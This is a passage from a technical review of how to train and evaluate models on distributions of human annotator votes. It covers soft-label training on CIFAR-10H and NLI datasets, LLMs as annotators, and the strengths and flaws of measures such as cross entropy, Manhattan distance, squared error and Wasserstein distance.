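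It is debatable whether one model's ratings should vary as much as those of 25 people. A model that always gave the average human rating might be useful despite having no variation. But the models' typical ratings were also wrong on many items. They were rarely near the middle of the scale, even for conclusions that people rated as moderately likely. When Kamath and colleagues asked 30 new people to rate the same 30 items, the new group's median ratings were close to the original group's across the whole scale. Pooling all eight models' answers brought the distributions closer to the human ones, but the new group's still matched better.

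Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, were more positive about pooling. They gave models the exact instructions that human annotators had received for an NLI task and treated each answer as coming from a separate participant. To get varied answers, they changed the generation settings, used different sizes of the same model, and combined different models. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but they also made judgments that people didn't and disagreed with one another in different ways. Their explanations were also less varied in style than people's. The researchers concluded that models can supply varied annotations but can't simply replace human annotators.

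*Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) found that giving models a few explanations from expert annotators brought the models' predictions significantly closer to the human distributions on NLI. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) found that model-written explanations worked about as well as human ones, as long as the labels being explained came from people.

*Seeing the Big through the Small* also used the models' predicted distributions to train smaller classifiers. Some sets of predictions were about equally far from the human votes but produced very different classifiers. The average distance doesn't show how the predictions differ from the votes, since one set may be overconfident on contested items while another is too uncertain on clear ones.

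## Does training on the full histogram improve the match?

In most experiments, models trained on annotation histograms match human votes better than models trained on one label per item. Much of the improvement comes from lower confidence, which takes few or no extra votes. The effect on accuracy is less consistent, and in some tests the model that matches human votes better picks the gold label less often.

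### Fifty-one votes per photo

Soft-label training means training a model on each item's annotation histogram instead of a single label. Much of the research on it uses CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels that Peterson and colleagues published in 2019. The images are the 10,000 test photos of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They are only 32 pixels wide, so people disagree about some of them. Each crowd worker labeled 200 photos. After removing 14 people who failed checks with obvious images, the researchers had 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photo. Most of the disagreement was on about 30% of the photos.

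Their first experiment tested whether histograms help networks recognise unfamiliar images. They trained eight kinds of neural network from scratch on sets of 9,000 photos, once with single labels and once with histograms. Training on histograms raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 photos. On a set of images much less like the training photos, where zebras, for example, count as horses, it raised average accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4%.

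Cross entropy against the gold labels improved more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second. A uniform guess over ten labels scores 2.3, so the networks trained on single labels did worse than a uniform guess on the second set. On held-out photos, the networks trained on histograms were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

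The second experiment measured the match with people directly. The networks first learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos and their single labels. The researchers then fine-tuned them on nine tenths of the CIFAR-10H photos and scored them on the remaining tenth, rotating the tenths so that every photo served as a test item. These are the cross entropies for VGG, one of the older networks:

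| VGG's training | Human votes | Gold labels | Gold labels, newly collected photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Single labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Single labels with mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Average histogram of the photo's category | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| The photo's own histogram | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| One randomly drawn vote at a time | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

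Mixup blends pairs of images, and their labels, into artificial training examples. It therefore produces softer labels without any human votes.

The fair baseline for the histograms is 0.54, because the drop from 0.71 to 0.54 came from training on 9,000 more photos. Later results from Gheibi and Ghazizadeh on the same photos imply that the votes have an average entropy of about 0.15 nats, which is the lowest cross entropy any model can reach. Subtracting this entropy shows that training on histograms instead of single labels roughly halved VGG's KL divergence, from about 0.39 to about 0.19.

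Peterson and colleagues also altered the images slightly to fool the networks. Under a simple attack, fine-tuning on histograms gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on single labels for five of the eight networks, and cross entropy was roughly half as high. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 1% with histograms and 0% with single labels, although the networks trained on histograms were less confident in their wrong answers.

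### One vote at a time

Training VGG on single votes worked about as well as training it on whole histograms, as long as a new vote was drawn at random each time a photo was used. This is because a random vote has the same expected loss as the histogram, and therefore the same expected gradient.

Take the bakery item, with vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and model B, which gives the labels probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Before a classifier computes its probabilities, it gives each label a raw score, and training pushes these scores up or down. The push from a single vote is 1 minus the model's probability for the chosen label, and minus the model's probability for each of the others:

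| Vote | Share of votes | Push on entailment | Push on neutral | Push on contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.6 | +0.45 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | −0.55 | +0.65 | −0.10 |
| Contradiction | 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.35 | +0.90 |
| Average | | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Training on the full histogram applies a push of p − q, the vote shares minus the model's probabilities. Training on single votes applies the same push on average, but the individual pushes are much larger and mostly cancel out over time.

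Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that the total variance of these pushes is 1 − Σ p_k², which is also the chance that two randomly drawn votes differ. The variance is 0.54 for the bakery item and zero for the soup item, so single votes add noise to training only on items that people disagree about.

To test whether the noise matters, they trained a ResNet-18 network on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H photos and tested it on the other 2,000. Using all the votes, the cross entropy was 0.505 after training on sampled votes, 0.510 on histograms and 0.728 on majority labels. The networks trained on sampled votes ended up in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Their largest curvature was 105, compared with 242 for histograms. But this made no clear difference to how well the predictions matched people's labels.

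Training on single votes may work better than training on histograms when each photo has few votes. With five votes per photo, sampled votes scored 0.560 and histograms 0.586 (lower is better), and with ten, the scores were 0.549 and 0.579. Single votes did better by 0.02 to 0.04 in all twelve comparisons, which covered three ways of presenting them and four numbers of votes.

None of the twelve comparisons is significant after correction for multiple testing, and none could have been, because five runs per setting can't give a p-value below 0.031 even if they all agree. The networks trained on histograms also scored worse with 50 votes (0.563) than with 25 (0.539), which is probably chance. The comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than this difference suggests, because the methods used the same photos and votes in each run.

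However, the sampled votes have to keep changing. Drawing a new vote only once every 50 passes through the data raised the network's cross entropy from 0.503 to 0.669.

### Text and larger models

The same two simple methods also do well on text. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets, covering hate speech, offensive language, misogyny, NLI, moral sentiment and legal problems. They fine-tuned language models with about 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

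Two of the methods were soft-label training and training on each vote as a separate example, so that an item with five votes appeared five times. Each beat majority-label training in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. They failed to beat it in partly different combinations.

Most of the failures were on the two of the six measures that depend only on which labels the model picks, not on its probabilities. On those two, training on separate votes beat training on majority labels in 19 of 26 settings, and training on histograms did so in 18. On the other four measures, some of them new, separate votes did better than majority labels in 49 of 52 settings and histograms in 50. Cross entropy wasn't among the six because Kurniawan and colleagues expected it to correlate highly with measures they had included.

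More complicated methods rarely did better. One computed the loss from only the vote to which the model gave the highest probability, and it did worse than training with majority labels on ChaosNLI and the Arabic misogyny dataset. This is to be expected because a model can reduce that loss to zero by putting all its probability on any label that received at least one vote.

Training on each vote separately makes the training set much larger, by a factor of 100 for ChaosNLI. Drawing a different vote on each pass, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did, avoids this increase. The extra training steps don't seem to be why separate votes worked, because giving the histogram method the same number of steps did not improve it.

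Llama 3 did better when trained on separate votes than on histograms on ChaosNLI and one hate speech dataset, although the two methods have the same expected loss. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from fitting one vote at a time. They also used default training settings for Llama throughout, which may suit one method better than the other.

### Knowledge of the items or lower confidence?

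A model trained on histograms might learn which items divide people, or it might just become less confident about everything. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, tested how much lowering confidence alone improves the match on NLI. They applied temperature scaling to the output probabilities of a RoBERTa model trained on single labels, which has the same effect as raising a language model's temperature. They chose one temperature per dataset so that the model's average entropy matched that of the human votes. Temperature scaling never changes which label is most probable, so it can't affect accuracy.

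For comparison, they replaced 10,000 single-label training items with 1,000 ChaosNLI items that had ten votes each, which kept the total number of votes the same. They tested on 500 other ChaosNLI items from each dataset. The "old" labels below are the original gold labels, and the "new" ones are the majority labels from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item.

| RoBERTa's training | SNLI: KL | SNLI: accuracy (old / new) | MNLI: KL | MNLI: accuracy (old / new) |
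|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.548 | 68.4% / 71.0% | 0.799 | 67.0% / 60.4% |
| Single labels, then temperature scaling | 0.281 | 68.4% / 71.0% | 0.324 | 67.0% / 60.4% |
| Some items with ten votes | 0.203 | 69.0% / 74.0% | 0.179 | 64.6% / 69.0% |

Temperature scaling cut KL divergence by 49% on SNLI and 59% on MNLI. On both datasets, that is 77% of the improvement from training on the ten-vote items. The remaining 23% may not all come from knowledge of particular items. The ten-vote items came from the same contested collection as the test items, so the model could also have learned that items of this kind usually divide people.

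The model still appears to have learned something about individual items from the votes. Smoothing had much the same effect on KL divergence as temperature scaling, but it left the model with no confident predictions on any item. After training on the ten-vote items, the model's predictions were confident on some items and uncertain on others, in proportions similar to people's.

Smoothing also spread probability across both entailment and contradiction, though annotators seldom hesitate between those two and usually hesitate between neutral and one of them. The smaller of the entailment and contradiction shares averaged 0.03 in the human votes, 0.06 after smoothing and 0.04 after training on the ten-vote items. Yet the scores improved further when Zhang and colleagues smoothed the SNLI predictions beyond the point where the average entropies matched, so a model that is less certain than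 people are can have a better KL divergence.

The photo experiments had similar results. Replacing each photo's histogram with the average for its category removes all information specific to individual photos but keeps general patterns, such as people confusing cats with dogs more often than with trucks. For VGG, training on these averages achieved 60% of the improvement from 0.54 to 0.34. DenseNet, another of the networks, matched people slightly better with mixup (0.36), which uses no human votes, than with category averages (0.39).

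In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments, training on histograms instead of majority labels improved cross entropy. Label smoothing achieved 47% of that improvement and mixup achieved 80%, but neither made the networks better at predicting which photos people disagree about. The correlation between the model's entropy and the entropy of the votes was 0.29 with majority labels, 0.21 with smoothing, 0.25 with mixup and 0.39 with histograms. In Kohli's NLI experiments, smoothing likewise improved KL divergence but not this correlation.

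Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also shuffled the histograms among the photos before training. Accuracy fell to 12%, and cross entropy rose to 2.30, the same as for a uniform guess. This is weak evidence that information about disagreement helps, because shuffling also removes the correct labels: a photo of a truck may get the votes for a frog. Shuffling only among photos with the same majority label would be a better test.

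### Better labels or softer labels?

New votes can also improve a model by correcting wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio separated this effect from the benefit of soft labels in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026). They collected new judgments on two sets of digit images, one handwritten and one that a neural network had generated by blending pairs of digits. About six people per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit, and an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the generated ones.

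They then trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new distributions. Going from the first to the second measures the effect of corrected labels, and going from the second to the third measures the effect of soft ones. The results below are for LeNet, a small image classifier, on images that people disagreed about, scored against the new judgments:

| LeNet's training | Handwritten: accuracy | Handwritten: KL | Generated: accuracy | Generated: KL |
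|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority labels | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| New distributions | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Corrected labels account for about half of the accuracy gain on the generated digits and none of it on the handwritten ones. Even after the correction, soft labels greatly reduced KL divergence on the handwritten digits. Lower confidence probably doesn't fully explain this reduction. A general loss of confidence should have raised KL divergence on handwritten images where everyone agreed, but it was about 0.18 with both the new majority labels and the new distributions.

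The generated digits originally had soft labels, which were distributions computed by a model. Networks trained on these labels matched people worse than networks trained on single human labels. Soft labels therefore don't help if they put the probability in the wrong places, though in this case the model's top label was often wrong too. Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately used simple images and small networks, so these effects may differ in size on harder tasks.

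### Can a better match lower accuracy?

A model that gets the top label wrong can still be closer to the votes than a confident model that gets it right, as on the bakery item. Training on histograms penalizes such mistakes only slightly when people are closely divided, so a model may make more of them. For example, if people split 55–45 and a model predicts 49–51, its KL divergence is only 0.007.

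Peterson and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on photos in any of their fine-tuning experiments with human labels. On NLI, whether accuracy drops depends on which labels count as correct. In the MNLI results from Zhang and colleagues, training on items with ten votes each lowered accuracy on the old gold labels by 2.4 points and raised it on the new ones by 8.6. The new labels are based on far more votes, but they come from the same crowd that labeled the ten-vote items, so some of the gain may come from the model learning that crowd's habits.

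The largest apparent loss comes from medieval Hebrew manuscripts. In *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026) trained a network to sort 715 pages from 171 manuscripts into 14 types of script. They derived the soft labels from expert scores for how closely each script resembled various regional styles and modes of writing, not from shares of votes. They compared soft labels with single labels only on manuscripts the network had not seen in training.

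Across all pages, soft labels reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's distribution and the expert's from 0.290 to between 0.251 and 0.256. Label smoothing didn't reduce the divergence, which was 0.300. Accuracy was 54% with single labels and 51% to 52% with soft ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The contrast was much sharper on 97 transitional pages, where no script type had as much as 60% of the expert's weight:

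| Training | Divergence from the expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.386 | 44% |
| Label smoothing | 0.351 | 43% |
| Soft labels (three versions) | 0.271 to 0.275 | 24% to 28% |

The loss of accuracy is less certain than it looks, because the 97 pages come from only 16 manuscripts and accuracy changed in only five of them (p = 0.19). With five changes, the p-value could not have been below 0.0625 even if accuracy had fallen in all five. Two repeat runs also showed losses, of 21 and 24 points, and in one of them accuracy fell in all five manuscripts where it changed.

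Some of the loss may also come from how Naryzhnyi and colleagues made the soft labels. The expert scored each script as square or cursive, and the researchers converted mixed scores mostly into a third type, semi-square. On 115 of the 690 pages with a usable distribution, the top script type after conversion differs from the page's single label. A network that reproduced the soft labels perfectly would get all 115 wrong. Label smoothing never changes the top label of a training target, which may be why it left accuracy almost unchanged.

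## Should another measure replace cross entropy?

Cross entropy is still a good default for comparing models on the same votes, as long as the ranking doesn't depend on how researchers handle predicted probabilities of zero. Its best-known critics prefer Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares of votes. Manhattan distance handles zeros better, but when items have only a few votes, a model can improve its score by exaggerating the majority label's share. Squared error avoids both problems, though it is less sensitive to rare labels.

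### How a competition dropped cross entropy

Much of the debate comes from Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions in which teams predict annotators' votes. In *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) scored the first edition with cross entropy and with F1, a gold-label measure similar to accuracy. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted final predictions. In predicting which of two jokes people would find funnier, that team had an F1 of 0.51, not far below the 0.56 of the organisers' model, but its cross entropy was five times as high, at 3.70 compared with 0.73. Uma and colleagues suggest that the team may have submitted plain labels, which cross entropy penalises as overconfident.

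*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), the second edition of the shared task, used cross entropy as the main measure. It had 30 teams and four datasets of yes-or-no questions about offensive, hateful, abusive or misogynistic text. On tweets about Brexit, the winning score was 0.235, and eight of the 25 teams did worse than the 0.69 that a 50–50 guess would get. Two teams had nearly the same F1 (86.1 and 86.5) but cross entropies of 0.33 and 1.02.

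The organisers' baseline put all its probability on the more common label and scored 2.72. Strictly, its score should be infinite, because it gave zero probability to a label that some people chose. The 2.72 makes sense if about 10% of the votes went to that label and the scoring program replaced each zero with one in a trillion. Replacing zeros with one in a hundred would have given the same baseline a score of 0.46, better than a 50–50 guess.

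In 2024, Rizzi and colleagues recalculated these rankings with other measures. Replacing cross entropy with Manhattan distance changed the rank of 79% of the teams, by an average of 2.1 places. So the choice of measure matters, but this comparison can't show which ranking is right. The change is also smaller than 79% suggests, because a team that climbs five places changes the ranks of six teams.

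Switching between Manhattan and Euclidean distance changed the rank of only 2% of teams. This agreement doesn't make either ranking more credible, because with two labels the distances differ only by a constant factor. Manhattan distance is 2|p − q| and Euclidean distance is √2|p − q|.

For the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues followed this advice and stopped using cross entropy. They used Manhattan distance for the first-round labels of VariErr NLI and for MultiPICo, which contains 18,778 online exchanges in nine languages that people labelled as ironic or not. Because annotators could give a VariErr item several labels, each label counted as a separate yes-or-no question.

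The other two datasets had ratings: about 7,000 replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, and 500 pairs of questions rated from −5 to 5 for how closely they paraphrased each other. For these, the organisers used Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the ratings into account. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. These are the three best teams overall and the two baselines, with lower scores better:

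| | Irony (Manhattan) | NLI (Manhattan) | Sarcasm (Wasserstein) | Paraphrase (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.449 | 0.746 | 1.200 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.382 | 0.792 | 1.120 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.233 | 0.835 | 0.983 |
| Same typical distribution for every item | 0.518 | 0.595 | 1.170 | 3.231 |
| Random predictions | 0.687 | 0.676 | 1.543 | 3.350 |

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa gave large language models examples of each annotator's earlier labels, while twinhter trained a smaller BERT model on pairs of texts and annotators. All three predicted individual votes and then added them up.

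### The properties that critics ask for

Rizzi and colleagues based their case against cross entropy on a list of properties that a measure should have. They checked four measures against the list for yes-or-no labels:

| Property | Cross entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the prediction and the target doesn't change the score | no | yes | yes |
| Scores stay within fixed limits | yes | yes | yes |
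| Going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly | no | yes | yes |
| If prediction 1 is closer to the target than prediction 2 is, it is also closer to prediction 2 than the target is | no | no | yes |
| Adding the same amount to both probabilities doesn't raise the score | no | no | yes |
| A perfect match gets the best score for its target | yes | yes | yes |
| A larger error gets a worse score | no | no | yes |
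| All perfect matches get the same score | no | yes | yes |
| Multiplying both probabilities by a constant changes the score accordingly | no | yes | yes |

Some of these results are wrong. Cross entropy has an upper limit only if zeros in the predictions are replaced with a small positive number. Manhattan distance also fails the fourth property as stated. If the target is 0.7, a prediction of 0.6 is closer to the target than a prediction of 0.9 is, but 0.6 is farther from 0.9 than 0.7 is.

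Several of the properties matter for distances on a map but have little to do with scoring predictions. Votes and predictions play different roles, so the score need not stay the same when they are swapped. The third property involves the distance between two models' predictions, which scoring against votes never uses. Perfect matches can get different scores, which is inconvenient when comparing datasets, but subtracting the entropy of the votes removes the difference.

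The properties about adding and multiplying resemble two that Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues defined for numerical outcomes in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017). For numerical outcomes, adding means something like moving every date forward by a year, which has no equivalent for unordered labels such as "neutral" and "entailment". Bellemare and colleagues also asked for a third property, that training on a small sample should on average push a model in the same direction as training on the whole population. KL divergence has this property, but Wasserstein distance doesn't. The property matters a great deal when each item has only a few votes, though Rizzi and colleagues don't include it in their list.

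### Is the penalty for zeros too harsh?

The complaint that a larger error can get a better score deserves more attention. In Rizzi and colleagues' example, 90% of votes go to one label and 10% to the other. A prediction of 100% and 0% is off by 10 points and has a cross entropy of 2.76, while a prediction of 70% and 30% is off by 20 points and has a cross entropy of 0.44.

The 2.76 depends almost entirely on what replaces the zero:

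| Minimum probability | Score for 100% and 0% | Score for 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 2.76 | 0.44 |
| One in a million | 1.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The two predictions score about the same with a minimum of 0.01, and their ranking reverses with any minimum above roughly 0.014. The example is therefore a good argument against tiny minimums but a weaker one against cross entropy.

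How people will use the probabilities determines whether it is worse to rule out a label that one person in ten chooses or to overestimate its share. Suppose a website sends a comment to a moderator if the model predicts that more than 5% of readers would find it offensive. If the true share is 10%, a prediction of 30% leads to the right decision and a prediction of zero leads to the wrong one. If the threshold is 20% instead, the comment should not be sent, so the prediction of zero leads to the right decision and the prediction of 30% does not.

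A heavy penalty is harder to justify when the dissenting vote could be a mistake, or when the model's probabilities come from a few sampled answers, which often miss rare labels. If there are two possible labels and a model gives the same one ten times, adding half an answer to each label's count before calculating the shares gives about 95% and 5%, a more sensible estimate than 100% and 0%.

For models that output probabilities directly, researchers can raise any value below a chosen minimum and rescale the rest so that the total is 1. This barely affects the other predictions. Researchers can also mix every prediction with a uniform guess, but that slightly changes which prediction scores best. If the uniform guess gets 2% of the weight and the true split is 90–10, a model scores best by reporting 90.8% instead of 90%. Under either method, researchers should choose the minimum before seeing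 the results, use it for every model and report it. If the ranking of models changes between minimums of 0.001 and 0.01, the ranking depends mainly on a few confident predictions.

### What Manhattan distance does with few votes

Suppose 70% of people would answer yes to a question, and five people chosen at random vote on it. A model that predicts 70% has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.346 from their votes. A model that predicts 80% has a smaller expected distance, 0.334, although its prediction is further from the true 70%.

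This happens because the best prediction under Manhattan distance is the median of the vote shares that different panels would produce. Raising a prediction slightly brings it closer to every panel with a higher share of yes votes and takes it further from every panel with a lower share. At 70%, about 53% of possible panels are higher and 47% are lower, so raising the prediction helps. It stops helping at 80%. The best predictions for other numbers of votes are:

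| People who would say yes | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 67% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The true share in every column is the best prediction under both cross entropy and squared error, because the best prediction under these measures depends on the average vote share rather than the median.

These figures are calculated on the assumption that annotators are a random sample. Bellemare and colleagues published the same result for Wasserstein distance, which is half the Manhattan distance when there are two labels. In one of their examples, the true probability is 60%, but the prediction that scores best on average is 100% with one sample and 67% with six. They also prove that, for any number of samples, there is some uncertain outcome for which the best-scoring prediction is 100%. With five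 votes, this happens whenever more than 87% of people would choose the same label.

Exaggerating improves the score only slightly on the 70% item, but more on lopsided ones. If 90% of people would say yes and five vote, a model improves its score from 0.24 to 0.20 by predicting certainty instead of the true share. A model could therefore improve its score by ignoring small minorities, which keeping every vote was partly meant to preserve.

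With one vote per item, Manhattan distance is equivalent to the linear score, which is improper. On the bakery item, where the population splits 60–30–10, the overconfident model A (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) has an expected distance of 0.87 from a single vote. Model B (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) nearly matches the population but has a worse expected distance of 1.11. Five votes are enough to put B ahead again, with an expected distance of 0.48 compared with 0.67 for A.

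Collecting more votes doesn't completely solve the problem, because a model may be unable to tell some items apart. Suppose 60% of the items in such a group have only yes votes and the other 40% are evenly split. The average share of yes votes is 80%, but the median is 100%, so the model gets the best score on Manhattan distance by predicting a unanimous yes for all of them.

Something like this may have happened when Kurniawan and colleagues trained models directly on a measure equivalent to Manhattan distance. On the Brexit tweets, one model learned to predict that nobody would call any tweet hateful. They blame label imbalance, which fits this explanation. All six annotators agreed on 69% of the tweets, and few votes were for hate, so the median share of hate votes is probably zero.

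Sampling error also makes Manhattan distances hard to compare between datasets. In the 2025 irony task, each exchange had about five votes, and the winning score was 0.42. Even a model that predicted the population's exact shares would have an average distance of 0.35 on items with a 70–30 split, 0.24 on items with a 90–10 split and zero on unanimous ones. Much of the winning team's error could therefore be sampling error.

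### Other ways to compare distributions

*Squared error*, also called the soft Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between predicted and actual shares. Unlike Manhattan distance, it is a strictly proper scoring rule. With n votes, its expected value for each label is

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n,

where p is the population's share and q is the model's probability. The second term is the same for every model, so small panels add noise but don't favour exaggeration. For one item with K labels, the score can't exceed 2, however confident the model is. Researchers should average the squares without taking square roots, because Euclidean distance has the same problem with few votes as Manhattan distance.

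Squared error hardly reacts to rare labels. If 2% of people choose a label, predictions of 0% and 4% get the same tiny penalty for it. This could matter if, for example, the label is a warning that a medical answer is dangerous.

In practice, squared error and the logarithmic measures often lead to the same conclusion. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) compared training on single labels with training on vote shares for recordings of emotional speech. Training on vote shares reduced KL divergence from 1.22 to 0.51 and squared error from 0.236 to 0.162, while a gold-label measure barely changed.

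*Jensen–Shannon divergence* averages the KL divergences of the votes and of the model's probabilities from the midpoint between the two. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. When votes are few, the prediction with the best expected score is also more extreme than the true share, though less so than with Manhattan distance. If 70% of people would say yes, the best prediction is 82% with one vote and 72% with five.

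Jensen-Shannon divergence can make a poor match look good. In an example from Kurniawan and colleagues, human labels split evenly between two classes, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. The divergence is only 0.07, so a score defined as one minus the divergence is 0.93. Some researchers report the square root of the divergence, which here is 0.27. Rizzi and colleagues do this but call the result "divergence", so comparing papers requires checking which formula each one used.

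Kurniawan and colleagues introduced *soft accuracy* to research on human label variation. It takes the smaller of the model's probability and the human share for each label, then adds these up to measure how much the two distributions overlap. It equals ordinary accuracy if every distribution has all its weight on one label. A soft accuracy of 0.79 means that 79% of the model's probability overlaps with the human distribution, which is easy to explain to people who don't know logarithms.

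For mutually exclusive labels, soft accuracy is one minus half the Manhattan distance, because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them. Total variation distance, which Riedler and colleagues use to compare judgments of captions and photos, is one minus soft accuracy. All three measures therefore have the same problem with few votes. The winning irony score, a Manhattan distance of 0.422, is equivalent to a soft accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for predicting the same distribution every time.

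Here is how the measures score models A and B on the bakery item, along with model C, which predicts 0.65, 0.35 and 0:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross entropy | 1.21 | 0.90 | infinite |
| Cross entropy, minimum probability 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Squared error | 0.145 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
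| Soft accuracy (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every measure ranks B first. Once zeros are raised to a reasonable minimum, every measure also ranks C second, though the gap between B and C varies by measure.

*Entropy correlation* measures whether a model's uncertainty rises and falls with people's, regardless of which labels each prefers. If people split 90–10 on some items and 60–40 on others, a model that predicts 10–90 and 40–60 gets a perfect correlation even though it always favors the label that fewer people chose. Entropy correlation is therefore useful only alongside another measure.

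Calibration error calculated from gold labels can penalize a model for matching the human votes, because it compares the model's confidence with how often its top label is right. A model that correctly predicts 62% support for the majority label will look underconfident if it always identifies that label. In Kohli's NLI experiments, models trained on majority labels had a calibration error of 0.036, compared with 0.098 for models trained on vote shares, although the models trained on vote shares matched the votes much better. When Kohli compared the predicted probabilities with the vote shares instead, the error was 0.090 for training on majority labels and 0.031 for training on vote shares.

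### Labels that have an order

If everyone rates a reply 5 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting a rating of 4 is a much smaller mistake than predicting 1. Cross entropy, squared error and Manhattan distance all treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving everything from 4 to 5 costs 1, while moving everything from 1 to 5 costs 4. For ratings one step apart, the formula is

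W = Σ |F_p(k) − F_q(k)|,

where F_p(k) is the share of votes at rating k or below, and F_q(k) is the model's probability for the same range. The largest possible distance is 5 on the sarcasm scale and 10 on the paraphrase scale, so the two columns of results in the 2025 competition aren't directly comparable. Dividing by the length of the scale turns the best scores into 0.15 for sarcasm and 0.10 for paraphrases.

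Wasserstein distance also favours medians, because each term in its formula is an absolute gap. This matters for the paraphrase dataset, which has only four ratings per item. Squaring the gaps before summing them gives the Cramér distance, also known as the ranked probability score, which still takes order into account but doesn't have this bias.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the difference by training networks to predict the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011. Training on Wasserstein distance gave clearly worse predictions than training on Cramér distance, even when measured by Wasserstein distance. Training on KL divergence gave slightly better likelihoods than training on Cramér distance, as expected, since it optimises likelihood directly. The ranked probability score thus looks like a better choice for rating scales with few votes, although, like Wasserstein distance, it assumes that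 all steps on the scale are equal in size.

### Which measures agree with experts?

Kurniawan and colleagues also tested measures against people's judgments. They used 11,000 descriptions of legal problems, each of which several lawyers had sorted into one or more of 33 areas of law. They trained RoBERTa and Llama 3 in 13 different ways, then showed 18 lawyers the predictions of two training methods for the same problem and asked which was more accurate. The lawyers first chose the relevant areas themselves, so that the predictions wouldn't influence their views. They made 1,248 comparisons, which Kurniawan and colleagues turned into a score for each training method. A good measure should rank the methods much as the lawyers did:

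| Correlation with lawyers' scores | RoBERTa | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Micro F1 on gold labels | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1 on gold labels | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Soft micro F1 extends soft accuracy to items that can have several labels. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting it with Jensen–Shannon divergence, and focusing on soft micro F1 when the results need to be easy to understand.

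The evidence for this recommendation is thin. Each correlation is based on at most 13 training methods, and none of the Llama 3 correlations is statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the highest one runs from about zero to 0.84. For RoBERTa, ordinary F1 did about as well as its soft version. In addition, the lawyers judged which prediction was more accurate, and a lawyer with a firm view of a case may prefer a confident prediction to one that matches the spread of opinion among lawyers.

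Kurniawan and colleagues' study doesn't show whether another measure should replace cross entropy, because they left cross entropy out, expecting it to agree closely with Jensen–Shannon divergence. That assumption is doubtful, since switching between the two measures changed the rank of 75% of the teams in Rizzi and colleagues' analysis, though the tiny value used in place of zeros may explain much of that. A useful follow-up would repeat Kurniawan and colleagues' test with squared error and cross entropy added, trying several minimum probabilities for cross entropy.

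### Choosing a measure

Researchers have not settled on one replacement. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses cross entropy as its main measure for CIFAR-10H photos, with KL divergence and accuracy beside it. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* reports cross entropy, Manhattan distance and squared error together. Kohli argues that no single measure should take priority everywhere because different measures answer different questions. The calculations and experiments above suggest these choices:

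| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Compare models on the same votes, including small panels | Cross entropy with a stated minimum probability, plus squared error as a check |
| Penalise models for missing rare labels | Cross entropy |
| Limit the effect of slips and extreme predictions | Squared error |
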